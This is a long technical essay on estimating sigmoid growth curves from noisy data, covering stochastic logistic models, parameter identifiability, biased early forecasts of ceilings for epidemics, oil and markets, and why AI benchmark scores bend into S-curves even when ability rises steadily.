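The researchers chose parameters that gave every model the same early growth rate, 0.01 per hour. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the five average curves were visually indistinguishable from the same logistic curve. (The lattice size printed for the last model is presumably a misprint, since it implies a ceiling of 800.)

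A forecaster can ignore the difference as long as conditions stay the same. But if the basic birth rate halves, the model with births only predicts that early growth slows from 0.01 to 0.005 per hour and the ceiling stays at 1,000. In the model with births and deaths, where the original birth and death rates are 0.0125 and 0.0025 per hour, early growth slows from 0.01 to 0.00375 and the ceiling drops to 750. The forecaster could not have worked out which would happen from averaged data collected before the change, however much there was.

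The scatter around the average contains some of the missing information. In a model with only births, births stop when the population reaches its ceiling, and the noise dies away. If the model includes deaths, individuals keep dying and being replaced, so the population keeps fluctuating. At a population of 1,000, the model with births and deaths has about 2.5 births per hour and the model with competition has 12.5, so fluctuations are larger in the competition model.

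Simpson and colleagues tested whether these differences were enough to identify the model. They reduced each run to one number, its largest deviation from the average curve, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each model from five runs, starting from equal odds. They repeated this 1,000 times for each model. The method identified the model with competition with near certainty, but it could not reliably separate the two models with births only, or the two with births and deaths. Using separate deviations for the first and last quarters of the run helped separate the two models with births and deaths.

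The test was favourable because the researchers knew the average curve, the parameters and the complete list of candidate models, and because all the noise came from chance births, deaths and movements. An ecologist with five field counts would know none of this. Still, the test used information in the noise that a least-squares fit discards.

### Fitting the noise along with the curve

The alternative to drawing a smooth curve through the data is to fit a stochastic equation, with the noise as part of the model. Baltazar-Larios, Delgado-Vences and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference for a Stochastic Generalized Logistic Differential Equation*, did this for the Richards curve with multiplicative process noise:

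dX = αX[1 − (X/K)^m] dt + σX dB

Here α is the growth rate, K the ceiling, m the shape parameter and B another Brownian motion. Unlike in de Vladar and Pen's model, the noise disturbs the population size directly, and the population tends to return to its ceiling afterwards.

The method first estimates σ from the sum of squared changes between readings, then finds the values of α and m that make the observed path most probable. When there are gaps between readings, it simulates many paths connecting them, averages those paths, re-estimates the parameters and repeats. The paper includes a proof that the estimates of α and m converge on the true values as the observation period grows.

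Their simulations also show how little the number of readings matters. In one experiment they simulated 1,000 populations over 10 units of time, with α = 1, m = 2 and σ = 0.05, and estimated the parameters from all the readings, a tenth of them or a hundredth:

| Readings per history | Average estimate of α | Typical error in α | Average estimate of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.004 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
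| 1,000 | 1.006 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 1.009 | 0.044 | 0.041 |

Baltazar-Larios and colleagues write that precision improves with more information. In this experiment, the estimate of σ did become more precise, but the typical error in the growth rate did not change.

The size of the error also shows the effect of saturation. If m is known, the smallest possible standard deviation for α is σ divided by the square root of ∫(1 − (X/K)^m)² dt. This integral is the effective length of the window, since its integrand is close to 1 while the population is small and close to 0 near the ceiling. For a population that starts at 5% of its ceiling, the integral is about 2.5 of the 10 units of time. The smallest possible error is therefore 0.032, compared with 0.016 if all 10 units counted fully. The actual error of 0.044 is somewhat larger because the method also had to estimate m.

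These results do not overturn de Vladar and Pen's. The noise was 10 to 50 times weaker than in their main illustration, though it entered the equation differently. The method also treated the ceiling as known, used data without measurement noise, and failed when m was one half or less.

### Separating process noise from measurement noise

With real data, an analyst has to estimate both kinds of noise. This is possible because process noise accumulates and measurement noise does not. Suppose that a quantity follows a random walk of strength ε and that each reading adds an independent error with a standard deviation of ν. The variance of the change between two readings taken a time h apart is

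ε²h + 2ν²

With ε = 1 and ν = 0.1, this comes to 0.03 for readings 0.01 apart, and two-thirds of it is measurement noise. For readings 1 apart, it is 1.02, and only 2% is measurement noise. Comparing short and long intervals therefore separates measurement noise from the rest, which is one benefit of frequent readings.

De Vladar and Pen briefly considered adding noise from "the measuring techniques" to their model, but their formula, dx/dt = xr + η, adds the noise to the population's growth. Its effects would accumulate, so it is actually process noise. Measurement error belongs in a separate equation for the measured value, as in the duck model.

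*Fast Bayesian parameter estimation for stochastic logistic growth models* (Heydari, Lawless and colleagues, 2013) fitted a model with both kinds of noise to yeast growth data. The data covered 10 cultures, with 27 readings each, from an experiment that photographed colonies over five days. The growth equation was the one above with m = 1, and a second equation described the error in each reading.

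Calculating the probability of the data under this model normally requires slow simulation. Heydari and colleagues replaced the equation with a linear approximation around the smooth curve, which let them use a Kalman filter. The filter predicts each reading from the earlier ones, then uses the difference between the predicted and actual readings to update its estimate of the true population. The team estimated that the approximation was about 50 times faster than their "exact" method.

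They first tested the method on simulated populations, where they knew the true rates. When the simulated measurement errors were additive, assuming multiplicative errors ruined the estimates:

| True growth rate | Estimate assuming additive errors | Estimate assuming multiplicative errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.99 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 4.01 | 3.02 |
| 6 | 5.86 | 3.39 |

In the first row, the estimated growth rate was too low because the estimated starting size was too high. The simulated population started at 0.0001, while the typical reading error was 0.005, or 50 times as large, so the early readings were almost pure error. A model with percentage errors assumes that small readings have small errors, so it fitted these readings closely and estimated a starting size of 0.0052. Growth from that size was by a factor of only about 33 instead of 1,500, which required a much lower rate.

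On the real yeast, the choice between additive and multiplicative errors affected the parameter estimates less. For the one culture whose estimates they report, Heydari and colleagues used the exact method and estimated a growth rate of 3.9 per day with additive errors and 4.1 with multiplicative ones. The estimated ceiling was 0.110 (in units of cell density) with both. But curves simulated from the fitted models came much closer to the data with additive errors. Their total squared error across the 10 cultures was 30, compared with 100 for multiplicative errors.

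The uncertainty in the yeast's growth rate is close to what the theory predicts. The estimated process noise was 0.17, and the effective window was only about 2.1 of the five days because the yeast spent the rest of the time near its ceiling. Those values give a minimum standard deviation of 0.11 per day, while the fit reported 0.17 per day. If the 10 cultures had the same true rate and independent noise, averaging their estimates would reduce the reported standard deviation to about 0.05 per day. This isn't possible for the sheep of Tasmania because there is only one population history to fit.

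The ceiling was easy to estimate partly because, in the equation, a population returns to it. Heydari and colleagues also fitted an older approximation that lacks this property, so its fluctuations keep growing after the curve has levelled off. With the same kind of measurement error, the uncertainty in the ceiling was 0.026 under the older approximation and 0.011 under their own. They also used a prior that excluded process noise above about 0.6, a limit they chose by eye to stop such noise from dominating the model. Their fits are therefore not evidence that yeast never behaves like de Vladar and Pen's populations.

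### Profile likelihood and regrowing coral

Even without process noise, a data set may not contain enough information to determine every parameter of a sigmoid. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023) distinguishes structural from practical identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if continuous, noise-free observations would determine it uniquely, and practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it well enough. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable even from early data, because perfect readings would show the slightest slowdown, but it may be far from practically identifiable when the readings are noisy.

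A profile likelihood tests practical identifiability. To profile the ceiling, for example, an analyst fixes it at 70, finds the best values of the other parameters and records the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under that fit. The analyst then repeats this at 71, 72 and so on. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* gives the usual cut-off, under which an approximate 95% confidence interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. At the edge of the interval, the data are about a seventh as probable as under the best fit. If the profile never drops that far on one side, the data do not limit the parameter in that direction.

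This is more informative than R² because it tests whether other values of the parameter would fit almost as well. *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models* applies it to regrowing coral. For the type of data in the study, the logistic curve's parameters were practically identifiable, but some parameters of the Gompertz and Richards curves were not. The Gompertz estimates also depended heavily on how the researchers treated the initial coral cover. The estimated timescale of regrowth was 625 days when they estimated the initial cover along with the other parameters, and 1,429 days when they ignored the uncertainty in it.

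The logistic curve is less sensitive, but still affected. For Lady Musgrave Reef, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* quotes earlier estimates of 0.913 per year for the growth rate, 79.7% of the area for the ceiling and 0.72% for the initial cover. Simpson, Bennett and Baker (2026), in *Parameter Estimation for Differential Equation Models Using Generalized Profiling*, used a different method on 11 measurements taken over 4,028 days at a reef near Lady Musgrave Island. They started with a flexible curve through every point and found the logistic parameters that best matched its slope. They then adjusted the curve to balance closeness to the data against agreement with the logistic equation. After 10 rounds, they had a growth rate of 0.0022 per day (about 0.8 per year), a ceiling of 81.2% and an initial cover of 1.18%.

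They describe their estimates as comparing "very well" with earlier ones. The ceilings agree to within 2%, but their growth rate of 0.80 per year is 12% lower and their initial cover is 63% higher. Slower growth from a higher starting point can produce nearly the same later curve, so the data determine the combination of the two better than either one alone.

A model can be wrong even when its parameters are identifiable. *Mathematical modelling and uncertainty quantification for analysis of biphasic coral reef recovery* (2024) describes earlier work by Warne and colleagues on reefs across the Great Barrier Reef. Almost half of the reefs recovering from coral cover of 10% or less first recovered more slowly, for about four years on average. Standard sigmoids don't include this slower phase, so a logistic fit to one of these reefs could give a narrow interval for a single growth rate that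 the coral never had.

A profile likelihood also depends on the assumed noise. The logistic fits to the Lady Musgrave data assume that the only noise is independent measurement error. If storms or warm years changed the growth itself, the confidence intervals would be too narrow, as happened in the epidemic simulations of King and colleagues.

### The dispute over the θ-logistic model

Ecologists argued over many of these problems after Richard Sibly and colleagues published *On the Regulation of Populations of Mammals, Birds, Fish, and Insects* in 2005. They fitted the θ-logistic model to more than a thousand series of population counts. In their dispute, it is easiest to write the growth rate as

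r(x) = r_m[1 − (x/K)^θ]

where r_m, the growth rate of a very small population, replaces de Vladar and Pen's ρ/θ. If θ is below 1, growth slows sharply while the population is still small and more gradually as it approaches the ceiling. Sibly and colleagues concluded that most of the populations followed this pattern.

De Vladar and Pen objected that noisy populations in their model are not centred on the path they would follow without noise, so the fitted parameters need not describe the underlying law. That objection depends on their model of growth, but Clark and colleagues raised a more general one in *The theta-logistic is unreliable for modelling most census data* (2010). They argued that r_m and θ can compensate for each other, so a fit can give both of them extreme and implausible values while their product stays about the same.

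The algebra supports them. Close to the ceiling, the growth rate is approximately −r_mθ(x − K)/K, which contains only the product of the two parameters. Two laws with the same product can look alike near the ceiling and differ greatly elsewhere:

| Population as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate with r_m = 0.5, θ = 1 | Growth rate with r_m = 5, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.495 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 0.450 | 1.03 |
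| 90% | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 110% | −0.050 | −0.048 |

If chance typically changes a population's yearly growth rate by 0.2, distinguishing a rate of 0.050 from one of 0.052 would take thousands of years of counts at 90% of the ceiling. A few counts at 10% of the ceiling could be enough, but a population that has been near its ceiling for decades provides none.

Clark and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not establish the pattern that Sibly and colleagues had reported, but they did not show that the opposite pattern is more common. A thousand series do not show which pattern is more common if most of them come from populations that stayed near their ceilings, because each series then leaves the same combination of parameters undetermined. The 2008 simulations that reached "optimistic" conclusions about estimating θ do not remove this difficulty for such populations.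 Counts of populations recovering from very low numbers would be more informative, since the two growth laws differ most there.

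## Sigmoid forecasts made before the curve has levelled off

Forecasters usually have the early part of a curve and want to know where it will level off, which is the opposite of the problem the ecologists had in the θ-logistic dispute. Predicting the plateau is difficult even without process noise.

### The damping term

Sandberg and colleagues write the growth of any sigmoid as

dy/dt = kH(y)y

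Here k is the growth rate while y is small. The damping term H(y) is the share of that rate that remains at size y. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling L. In the logistic curve it falls linearly with y, so H(y) = 1 − y/L.

Rearranging gives H(y) = (dy/dt)/(ky), so growth data determine H only at sizes y has already reached. The ceiling is the size at which H reaches 0, and the inflection point comes at the size where H(y)y is largest. Early data include neither, so a forecaster has to guess the values of H at larger sizes.

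Estimating the ceiling from early data is hard even when the curve is known to be logistic. Suppose y has reached 5. Its proportional growth rate has fallen to 95% of the initial rate if the ceiling is 100, and to 97.5% if the ceiling is 200. The forecaster has to detect that small difference while estimating the initial rate from the same readings.

In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the form of H. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, explains that the logistic form assumes everyone in an epidemic has the same number of contacts, drawn at random from the whole population. Once half the population has caught the disease, half of an infected person's contacts have caught it too, so relative growth falls to half its initial value. Real people mostly meet the same family and colleagues, and they change their behaviour during an epidemic, so H can take many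 other forms.

Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which early data contain no information about the ceiling at all:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Growth is exactly exponential until y reaches half the ceiling, L/2, which is also the inflection point, and then damping begins abruptly. Two such curves with the same start and the same k, but ceilings of 2 and 5, are identical until y reaches 1. At y = 0.9, a forecaster with infinitely many perfect readings could not tell whether growth was about to slow.

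Waiting for the inflection point doesn't fully solve this. In another of their examples, H = 1 − y until the inflection point at y = 0.5, and then H falls linearly with a slope of −1, −1.5, −2 or −3. The curves are the same up to the inflection point, but their ceilings are 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67 respectively.

These formulas are artificial, but Sandberg and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulated epidemic with two groups of people, A (10% of the population) and B (90%). In the first version, 30% of A and 80% of B were immune, and infected people became infectious after a day. In the second, only 10% of A and nobody in B was immune, but infected members of B took ten days to become infectious. The case counts matched for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. At most 25% of the population could catch the disease in the first version, compared with 99% in the second.

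### What each stretch of data reveals

Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when a parameter changes. *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability* (Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues, 2018) applied a version of it to a sigmoid growth model. According to Sandberg and colleagues' summary, early readings are sensitive to the growth rate but hardly to the ceiling, and the reverse is true after the inflection point.

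The size of the effect is easy to calculate for the logistic curve with k = 1, L = 1 and t₀ = 0. Suppose that an observer takes one reading per unit of time from t = −5 onwards, each with an independent error of 0.05, and has to estimate all three parameters. The Cramér–Rao bound gives these minimum standard deviations for unbiased estimates:

| Time of last reading | Share of ceiling reached | Error in rate (true value 1) | Error in ceiling (true value 1) |
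|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The bound is a rough guide when errors are this large, so 7.2 means only that the readings contain almost no information about the ceiling. Between t = 1 and t = 4, the error in the ceiling falls nearly sevenfold, while the error in the rate only halves.

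The rate is also uncertain early on, because an error of 0.05 is larger than any of the first three values of y. If the errors are instead proportional to y, at about 5% of each reading, five readings up to t = −1 can determine the rate to within about 4%, but the ceiling only to within about 43%.

Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, ran a similar test by simulation. He took 16 random times between −5 and −2 on the same curve, added errors of 0.05 and planned to fit a logistic curve to 1,000 such data sets, but his least-squares software stopped because it could not find a best fit. It failed again with times up to 0, the inflection point. With times up to 2 it worked, and the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With times up to 3 the range was 0.90 to 1.18. Taking more readings over the same period narrowed these ranges, but the fits that had failed still failed.

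A Bayesian method always returns an answer, which may come mostly from the prior, the range of values the analyst considered plausible beforehand. Sandberg and colleagues sampled the same curve at t = −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, with errors of the same size, and estimated the ceiling 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate. They took this as evidence that knowing the rate helps.

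This is weak evidence, because the prior treated all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average was 1, which happened to be the true value. A forecaster with no data would also have answered 1. A true ceiling of 0.5 or 1.8 would have made a fairer test. The prior had a standard deviation of 0.58, far below the bound of 7.2 for these five readings, so it influenced the estimates much more than the readings did. The estimates were also more scattered with the rate supplied (a standard deviation of 0.19, against 0.14 without it). If those figures describe the spread across the 500 trials, a single estimate was typically off by about 0.18 without the rate and 0.19 with it.

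### Why fitted curves flatten too soon

Early fits also tend to place the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic person by person and fitted a new logistic curve as each day's cases came in. Until the true inflection at about t = 20, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast. They also found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. For a logistic curve these are the same bias, because its inflection point lies at half the ceiling. Someone who refitted the curve every week would conclude each time that growth was about to slow. A sigmoid fitted to METR's AI time horizons placed the inflection point in June 2025, and the same bias may have affected that estimate.

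Part of the bias probably comes from discarding fits that have no finite ceiling. If the last few readings are low by chance, growth seems to be slowing, and the best fit has a low ceiling. If they are high by chance, growth looks faster than exponential, and the best fit has no finite ceiling. Analysts who discard the second kind of fit are left with the low ceilings.

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) wrote that all fitting programs are generally biased toward a low ceiling, and that larger errors in the data make the bias worse. He estimated that he had made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits in 22 years.

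Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured it for the Bass model, which marketers use to forecast sales of new products. In the Bass model, some people adopt a product independently and others imitate earlier adopters:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

N is the number of adopters so far, m is the ceiling, p is the strength of independent adoption and q is the strength of imitation. The researchers refitted the model to 12 real innovations as later data arrived. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%.

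A growing market alone could have caused that drift, so they also simulated data from the Bass model with a fixed ceiling, and the estimates drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low even though the model was exactly right. For six innovations, making the model more flexible by adding parameters made the estimates drift more.

### Oil and epidemics

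In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production did peak in 1970, although hydraulic fracturing lifted it to new records almost half a century later. World production kept rising after 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected later forecasts of the world peak and found that forecasters kept predicting it was imminent. Not all of these forecasts came from fitted sigmoids, so they are better evidence of a general habit among forecasters than of a fault in curve fitting.

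The COVID-19 forecasts are more direct evidence. Sandberg and colleagues describe a paper published in July 2020 that used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. Reported cases passed that number the same month. *Exploratory analysis of COVID-19 propagation using logistic model* (2025) reports more than 772 million cases by the end of 2023, which is about 55 times the forecast.

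Outcomes have also fallen outside forecasters' error ranges. *Predication of Inflection Point and Outbreak Size of COVID-19 in New Epicentres* (2020) used data that ended before the inflection point to forecast about 2.5 million cases each for Brazil and India, with a range of 1.1 to 4.3 million. By the end of 2020, Brazil had reported about 7.7 million cases and India about 10.3 million.

These failures have two causes that are hard to separate. A fit can underestimate the current wave, or it can get that wave right and miss the next one, as happened in Egypt. Deif and El-Naggar (2021), in *Modeling the COVID-19 spread, a case study of Egypt*, report that their logistic model predicted the peak and final size of the first wave with high accuracy. A second wave arrived while their paper was under review, and they had to redo the study. An analyst can add another sigmoid for each past wave,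 as *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, does for two steps in the US epidemic between March and July 2020, but this does not predict when another wave will start.

Errors within a single wave are easier to see in smaller outbreaks. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted Richards curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. For the second phase, the estimated final number of cases was 223 with data up to 25 May, 271 with data up to 29 May and 249 with data up to 6 June. Growth began to slow on 24 May, but the fits could not detect this until 31 May. They detected two earlier turning points five and ten days late, one of which marked a renewed rise in cases. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found a similar pattern for Zika in Brazil, where estimates of the final size settled only once the data extended slightly past the turning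 point.

A model with an explicit mechanism can run into the same problem if its parameters come from the same early data. *Predictability* (2020) used a model that divides people into groups such as susceptible and infected, and fitted it to Spanish data from before the peak. The fitted model gave only a 26% probability of a peak, which came around 18 April 2020. Even with data from after the peak, the date when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months. The form of the model still matters. *Measuring the worldwide spread of COVID-19 using a comprehensive modeling method* found that logistic fits generally gave smaller epidemics than another model of this type.

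Choosing the best-fitting curve does not remove the problem. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by the timing of their inflection points. They then tried to identify which model had generated simulated data. They could identify the right class more easily than the best model, and concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance". Averaging the forecasts of several plausible models tended to work better than relying on any one.

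### Forecasts that worked

Forecasts do much better after the inflection point. *Weather-inspired ensemble-based probabilistic prediction of COVID-19* (2020) fitted a logistic curve to the first 25 days of Chinese case counts from 22 January 2020. The curve's inflection point was on day 18. Its typical error was 1,603 cases, compared with 1,196 for a curve fitted to all 45 days, in an outbreak that had reached 68,482 cases by the end of the period. The 25 days of data included a week of slowing growth, and strict controls kept a second wave from starting soon afterwards.

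*Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast, completed on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the outbreak's turning point on 13 April. This one success isn't enough to judge the method, because a method that always places the turning point a few days ahead will be right once in every outbreak. One would also need the forecasts it would have made on 1 April and 5 April.

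Forecasters of technology markets often have an independent idea of the ceiling, which forecasters of epidemics do not. Christodoulos and colleagues (2011) forecast broadband adoption in two large regions after growth had passed its inflection point, and checked the forecasts against 6 to 30 months of held-back data. They estimated the ceiling with a diffusion model and used it to guide a separate method that extends recent trends. The combination beat two standard diffusion models, one of them the Gompertz curve, and they attributed its success mainly to the estimated ceiling. In their literature review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam (2001) likewise found that forecasts with a fixed, data-based ceiling are hard to beat, and that simple models tend to forecast better than complex ones.

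Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, were more optimistic about fits made at the halfway point. From some 35,000 fits to simulated logistic data, they concluded that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. This must depend on the number of points. If the readings are spread as in the table above, up to the inflection point, and each has a 10% error, the Cramér–Rao bound implies that about 40 are needed to reach that accuracy. With six readings, the standard deviation of the estimated ceiling is about 33%. Their conclusion also assumes that the true curve is logistic.

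Modis defended that assumption by treating logistic growth as a natural law that holds wherever something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. His own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, although he had tried to correct for the low-ceiling bias. He replied to critics that 18% was within the expected error. That is a fair defence of this one forecast, but such a wide error range makes the forecast less useful. He also exempts unprecedented events from his law, which makes it hard to test.

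### When the remedies fail

If the data barely constrain a parameter, the forecaster needs information from elsewhere. *Think before you fit* (2025), a review of models in systems biology, recommends measuring other outputs, refining the model and adding prior knowledge. For sigmoids, the most valuable prior knowledge is the ceiling. With the five readings up to t = −1, the minimum error in the date of the inflection point is about 11 units of time if the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling and about 0.5 if they know it.

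That improvement requires the curve to be logistic, since knowing the ceiling is not enough to work out how H falls on the way there. The ceiling must also be the level at which the curve will flatten, not just an upper limit. Population size limits how many people a disease can infect, but an epidemic can stop well short of that. In a simple model with random mixing, spread begins to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. That share is 33% for an R₀ of 1.5 and 67% for an R₀ of 3. Early in an epidemic of a new disease, R₀ may well be uncertain by that much, and people may change their behaviour in response to the forecast.

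Forecasters must also decide which quantity has the ceiling. Modis fitted sigmoids to both Microsoft's total revenue since its founding and its quarterly revenue. The first model implies that quarterly revenue will eventually fall to zero, and the second implies that it will level off and stay high. He preferred the first because he thought the company was filling a limited niche, not because of how well the curve fit the data.

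An estimated ceiling can't replace a known one when judging whether a forecast is reliable. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, proposed judging reliability by comparing the latest case count with the fitted ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues cite their rule of thumb that predictions become reliable once the count exceeds a third of the ceiling, and point out that the paper greatly underestimated the actual ceilings. The rule is close to circular because the ceiling comes from the fit being judged. If early fits put the ceiling at about twice the current count, the forecast will pass the test almost from the beginning.

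Knowing the growth rate helps less than knowing the ceiling. For the same five readings, it lowers the minimum error in the ceiling estimate from 7.2 to 2.0, which is still twice the ceiling itself. Using a known rate also fails if it comes from a similar case, such as an earlier variant of a virus, that turns out to differ.

Once growth has passed its inflection point, symmetry can help forecast the ceiling. If H(y)y is symmetric around its peak, the ceiling is exactly twice the level at the inflection point, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first. But few processes are guaranteed to be symmetric. A Gompertz curve, for example, has its inflection point at 37% of its ceiling, so doubling that level gives an estimate 26% too low.

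Sandberg and colleagues more cautiously suggest reading a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. This is a sensible default because such fits usually underestimate the ceiling, but noise alone can push an estimate above the true value. Cook's highest fitted ceiling was 1.70 when the true one was 1, even with data from beyond the inflection point.

The form of the damping can also make the estimate of the ceiling too high. Suppose a forecaster has perfect readings and picks the logistic curve that matches the current relative growth rate and how fast that rate is falling as y grows. If the true curve is a Gompertz curve at 10% of its ceiling, the estimate is 33% of the true ceiling. If it is a Richards curve with α = 2 at half its ceiling, the estimate is 125% of the true ceiling. The estimate is therefore too low when damping starts early and then eases, and too high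 when damping starts late and then strengthens. These two examples contradict the advice of Sandberg and colleagues to treat the estimate as an upper bound if damping sets in quickly.

In their 2001 review, Meade and Islam write that a model's short-term forecasts are a good indicator of whether the model is appropriate. This check works best once the curve has begun to bend. Well before the inflection point, an exponential curve and logistic curves with very different ceilings give nearly the same short-term forecasts, so accurate predictions at that stage do not show which curve will hold later.

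## Why AI benchmark scores follow S-curves, and how noisy they are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Scores can't pass 100%, but an exponential fitted to them soon predicts scores that do. The 2026 blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* discusses an exponential fitted to scores on GDPval, which compares models' work with that of human experts. The curve doubled every 237 days and was at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% in late April.

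The post reasonably argues that a logistic curve suits GDPval and three other benchmarks better. All four have the same upper limit, so their scores would bend even if ability rose steadily. The post is therefore wrong to take the bend as evidence that AI is improving more slowly.

### Steady ability, bending scores

Let c be a model's ability and b the difficulty of a test, measured on the same scale. A common model of test scores is

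score = σ(a(c − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope a is the sharpness of the test, meaning how quickly the score rises as ability passes that level. If ability grows at a constant rate g, so that c = gt, the score becomes

score = 1/(1 + e^(−ag(t − b/g)))

This is a logistic curve in time, with a ceiling of 1, a rate of ag and an inflection point at b/g. A fit to the scores can therefore estimate the product of the test's sharpness, a, and the growth rate of ability, g, but not either one alone. This is true even of continuous, noise-free scores on one test, because doubling g and b while halving a leaves every score unchanged.

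Two real tests show how much the slope matters. WeirdML tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles. The research organisation Epoch AI puts both at a difficulty of 145.4 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general ability, but estimates a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Epoch AI also estimates that the best "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. If ability always rose at that rate, the expected scores would be:

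| Years from the midpoint | Ability (ECI) | WeirdML score | ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 117.4 | 10% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 131.4 | 25% | 5% |
| 0 | 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 159.4 | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | 173.4 | 90% | 99.7% |

ARC-AGI scores would rise by 45 percentage points in the first year after the midpoint and by less than 5 in the second, although ability grew by 14 ECI points in both years. Logistic fits would give rates of 2.94 per year for ARC-AGI and 1.12 for WeirdML, a 2.6-fold difference, even though the underlying growth in ability is the same. If ability grew by only 6 ECI points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for models without this kind of reasoning, ARC-AGI's rate would be 1.26, close to WeirdML's rate when ability grows by 14 points a year.

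A score can therefore level off while ability keeps growing. Near the ceiling, the score hardly depends on how fast ability grows. If a model scores 95% on ARC-AGI, another year of ability growth at 14 points would raise the score to 99.7%, half that growth would raise it to 98.8%, and twice that growth to 99.99%.

A score that levels off well below the ceiling is more informative. In this model, steadily rising ability eventually brings every score to the ceiling, so a long plateau at 60% on sound questions would suggest that ability had stopped rising on that kind of task.

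### A ceiling known in advance

A benchmark's ceiling can be estimated in advance, unlike that of the Tasmanian sheep population in 1818. It is roughly 100% minus the share of faulty questions. If 5% of the answers in the marking key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that there can also be a floor, since random guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%. Analysts can adjust for both. For WeirdML, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by the gap between the guessing rate and the highest attainable score.

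A benchmark saturates when the best models score too close to its ceiling to be told apart. Knowing the ceiling makes it much easier to forecast when this will happen, but a test's ceiling gives no information about any limit to AI's abilities. Epoch AI notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no maximum.

A small error in the assumed ceiling distorts ability estimates most when scores are near the top. Converting a score p into ability means taking its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which reverses σ. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2 if the ceiling is 100%. If faulty questions lower the ceiling to 94%, the same score is 96% of the attainable marks, and the log-odds are 3.1. With ARC-AGI's slope, the difference equals 4.4 ECI points, or nearly four months of progress at 14 points a year.

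### Sampling error

Much of the error in benchmark data is measurement noise, since a score that is low by chance doesn't change the model's ability or that of the next model. AI development also has process noise, because a discovery that comes a year late delays the models that build on it.

The simplest source of measurement noise is the limited number of questions. If a test has n questions drawn at random from a large pool, and a model would answer a share p of the pool correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points when p is 50% and 1.5 points when p is 95%.

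Scores near the ceiling thus look more precise, but they give less precise estimates of ability. The curve is so flat there that a small change in score corresponds to a large change in ability. On the log-odds scale, the standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)), which grows towards both ends:

| True score | Error in percentage points | Error in log-odds | Error in ECI points, with ARC-AGI's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
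| 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 | 3.4 |

At 14 points a year, the error equals two or three weeks of progress at a score of 50% and about three months at 99%. A model with a true score of 99% also has a 13% chance of getting all 200 questions right, which would make the log-odds of its measured score infinite.

Ordinary least squares on raw scores ignores this pattern. Epoch AI's current method accounts for it by assuming that the standard deviation is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), as in sampling error, but it estimates the overall amount of noise separately for each benchmark.

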